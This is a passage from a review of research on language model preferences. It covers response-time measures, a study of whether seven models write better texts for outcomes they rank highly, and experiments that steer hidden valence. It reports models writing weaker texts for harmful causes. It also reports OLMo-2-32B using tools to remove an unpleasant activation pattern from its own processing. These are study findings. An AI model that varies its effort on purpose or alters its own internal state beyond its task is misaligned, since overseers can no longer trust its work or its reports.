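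The theorem applies only if a model's reasoning gets shorter as the perceived gap grows. Reasoning length also depends on how much arithmetic a question needs, on training that rewards thoroughness, and on any limit the researcher sets. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, independent variation in response times doesn't undermine the method as long as it doesn't systematically reverse the relationship between gap and speed. A model could reverse that relationship by reasoning longer about important choices, including those where one option is much better.

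A researcher could test whether a model's reasoning gets shorter as its preference gets stronger by using pairs whose gaps are known. For example, two lotteries with 50% and 52% chances of the same prize are closer in value than two with 50% and 90% chances, and the prompts are equally long. If reasoning reliably got shorter as the chances moved apart, and did the same for outcomes whose probability equivalents were already known, its length might be a usable measure of preference strength for new pairs.

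Even then, it would measure the preferences of a model that reasons. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning pushes models towards maximising expected value, so a split in single-letter answers may disappear when the model reasons before answering. In that case, the length of the reasoning can't explain the original 60%.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they choose?

People often put more effort into getting things they want more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of seven language models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

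The researchers began with forced choices and used them to fit a separate utility ranking for each model in each of four areas. Three areas were about saving the lives of people from different religions, people from different countries, and different animals, and the fourth was about political policies. The rankings were orderly, and on average they predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

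Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which text was better in each of the 8,400 pairs.

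To check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice, Zhou and Ackerman ran further comparisons with other changes to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, that the text from the first prompt won.

| Prompts compared | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
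| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a highly ranked outcome made no clear difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the instruction to make an effort helped in 25. Offering highly ranked outcomes also didn't improve on the ordinary prompt. The effort instruction easily did, so the models weren't already writing as well as they could. Turning reasoning on for the essays didn't change the result.

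Larger utility gaps didn't reliably produce better texts either. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the win rate didn't rise steadily across the pairs with smaller gaps. The high rate in the top tenth may come from models writing worse for policies they ranked very low, much as they did for harmful causes.

The experiment is good evidence that these rankings don't have a large effect on writing quality. A small effect is still possible, especially for grant abstracts, where the interval ran from 49.5% to 58.3%. The judges also declared ties in more than half of the pairs, so they might have missed slight differences.

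It is harder to conclude that the models don't care about the outcomes. For an agent that maximises expected utility, extra effort is worth

$$\Delta P \times \big(U(\text{outcome}) - U(\text{no outcome})\big)$$

where ΔP is how much the agent thinks the effort would raise its chance of winning. If a model thinks the competition is invented, ΔP is zero and even a very strong preference should have no effect. This is the familiar problem of a belief multiplied by a utility. The weaker texts for harmful causes suggest that the models did pay attention to what the sponsor would fund, but training to avoid harmful requests could have this effect without any calculation about winning.

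Developers also train models to do good work whatever the user's purpose, so a model's effort might not depend on its preferences the way a person's does. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that preferences act as incentives or affect behaviour in other contexts. Their result supports the conclusion about incentives for these tasks, but the evidence on other behaviour is more mixed. They cite work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. According to *AI Wellbeing*, models also try to end bad experiences when they can.

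*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' reported motivation for a task with their choices, effort and performance. It compares different tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman keep the task the same and change the reward. A model that reports high motivation for a task may be predicting that it will do the task well, so a link between reported motivation and performance wouldn't show that the model works harder for what it values.

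If a model split its choices between the malaria programme and the school meals but reliably wrote better texts for the malaria programme in the effort test, with equal chances of winning, that would count against indifference. Finding no difference would rule out very little, because the test found none even between outcomes that models rank far apart. The average utility gap between those outcomes was 2.18, which would mean choosing the preferred outcome about 99% of the time if the combined spread in the Thurstonian model were 1.

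### Changing the value while the text stays the same

All these methods measure preferences that a model already has. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) instead tried to create one while keeping everything the model could read the same. They compared a model's internal activity on passages about pleasant states, such as serenity, with its activity on passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread. The difference gave them a pattern they could add to the model's activity while it processed other text.

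The model first wrote several short passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without interference. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the same text again and added the pleasant or unpleasant pattern only during the passages about one zone. They switched the pattern off before asking the model to choose a zone. The words were identical in every condition, but the model's stored record of its earlier processing differed.

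The stronger the pleasant pattern, the more the model favoured that zone, and the unpleasant pattern had the opposite effect. Five of the seven models showed this clearly. Differences in the visible text can't explain the shift.

The effect could still come from a change in belief. It was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and as large when the model predicted the choice of someone who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model represents the hidden pattern as a property of the zone, available to anyone who chooses. The model may therefore have come to believe that one zone is nicer, in which case its choice changed for the same reason it would have if the text had described better weather there.

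Berg and Kaiser also gave one of the models, OLMo-2-32B, tools to add or remove the patterns itself. It didn't seek out the pleasant pattern, but it regularly removed the unpleasant one. It did so more often at higher strengths, and more often than it removed random patterns. The test involved no zones, so a belief about a place can't explain the removals. But the model could see what it wrote under the unpleasant pattern, and it may have removed the pattern because the writing looked faulty.
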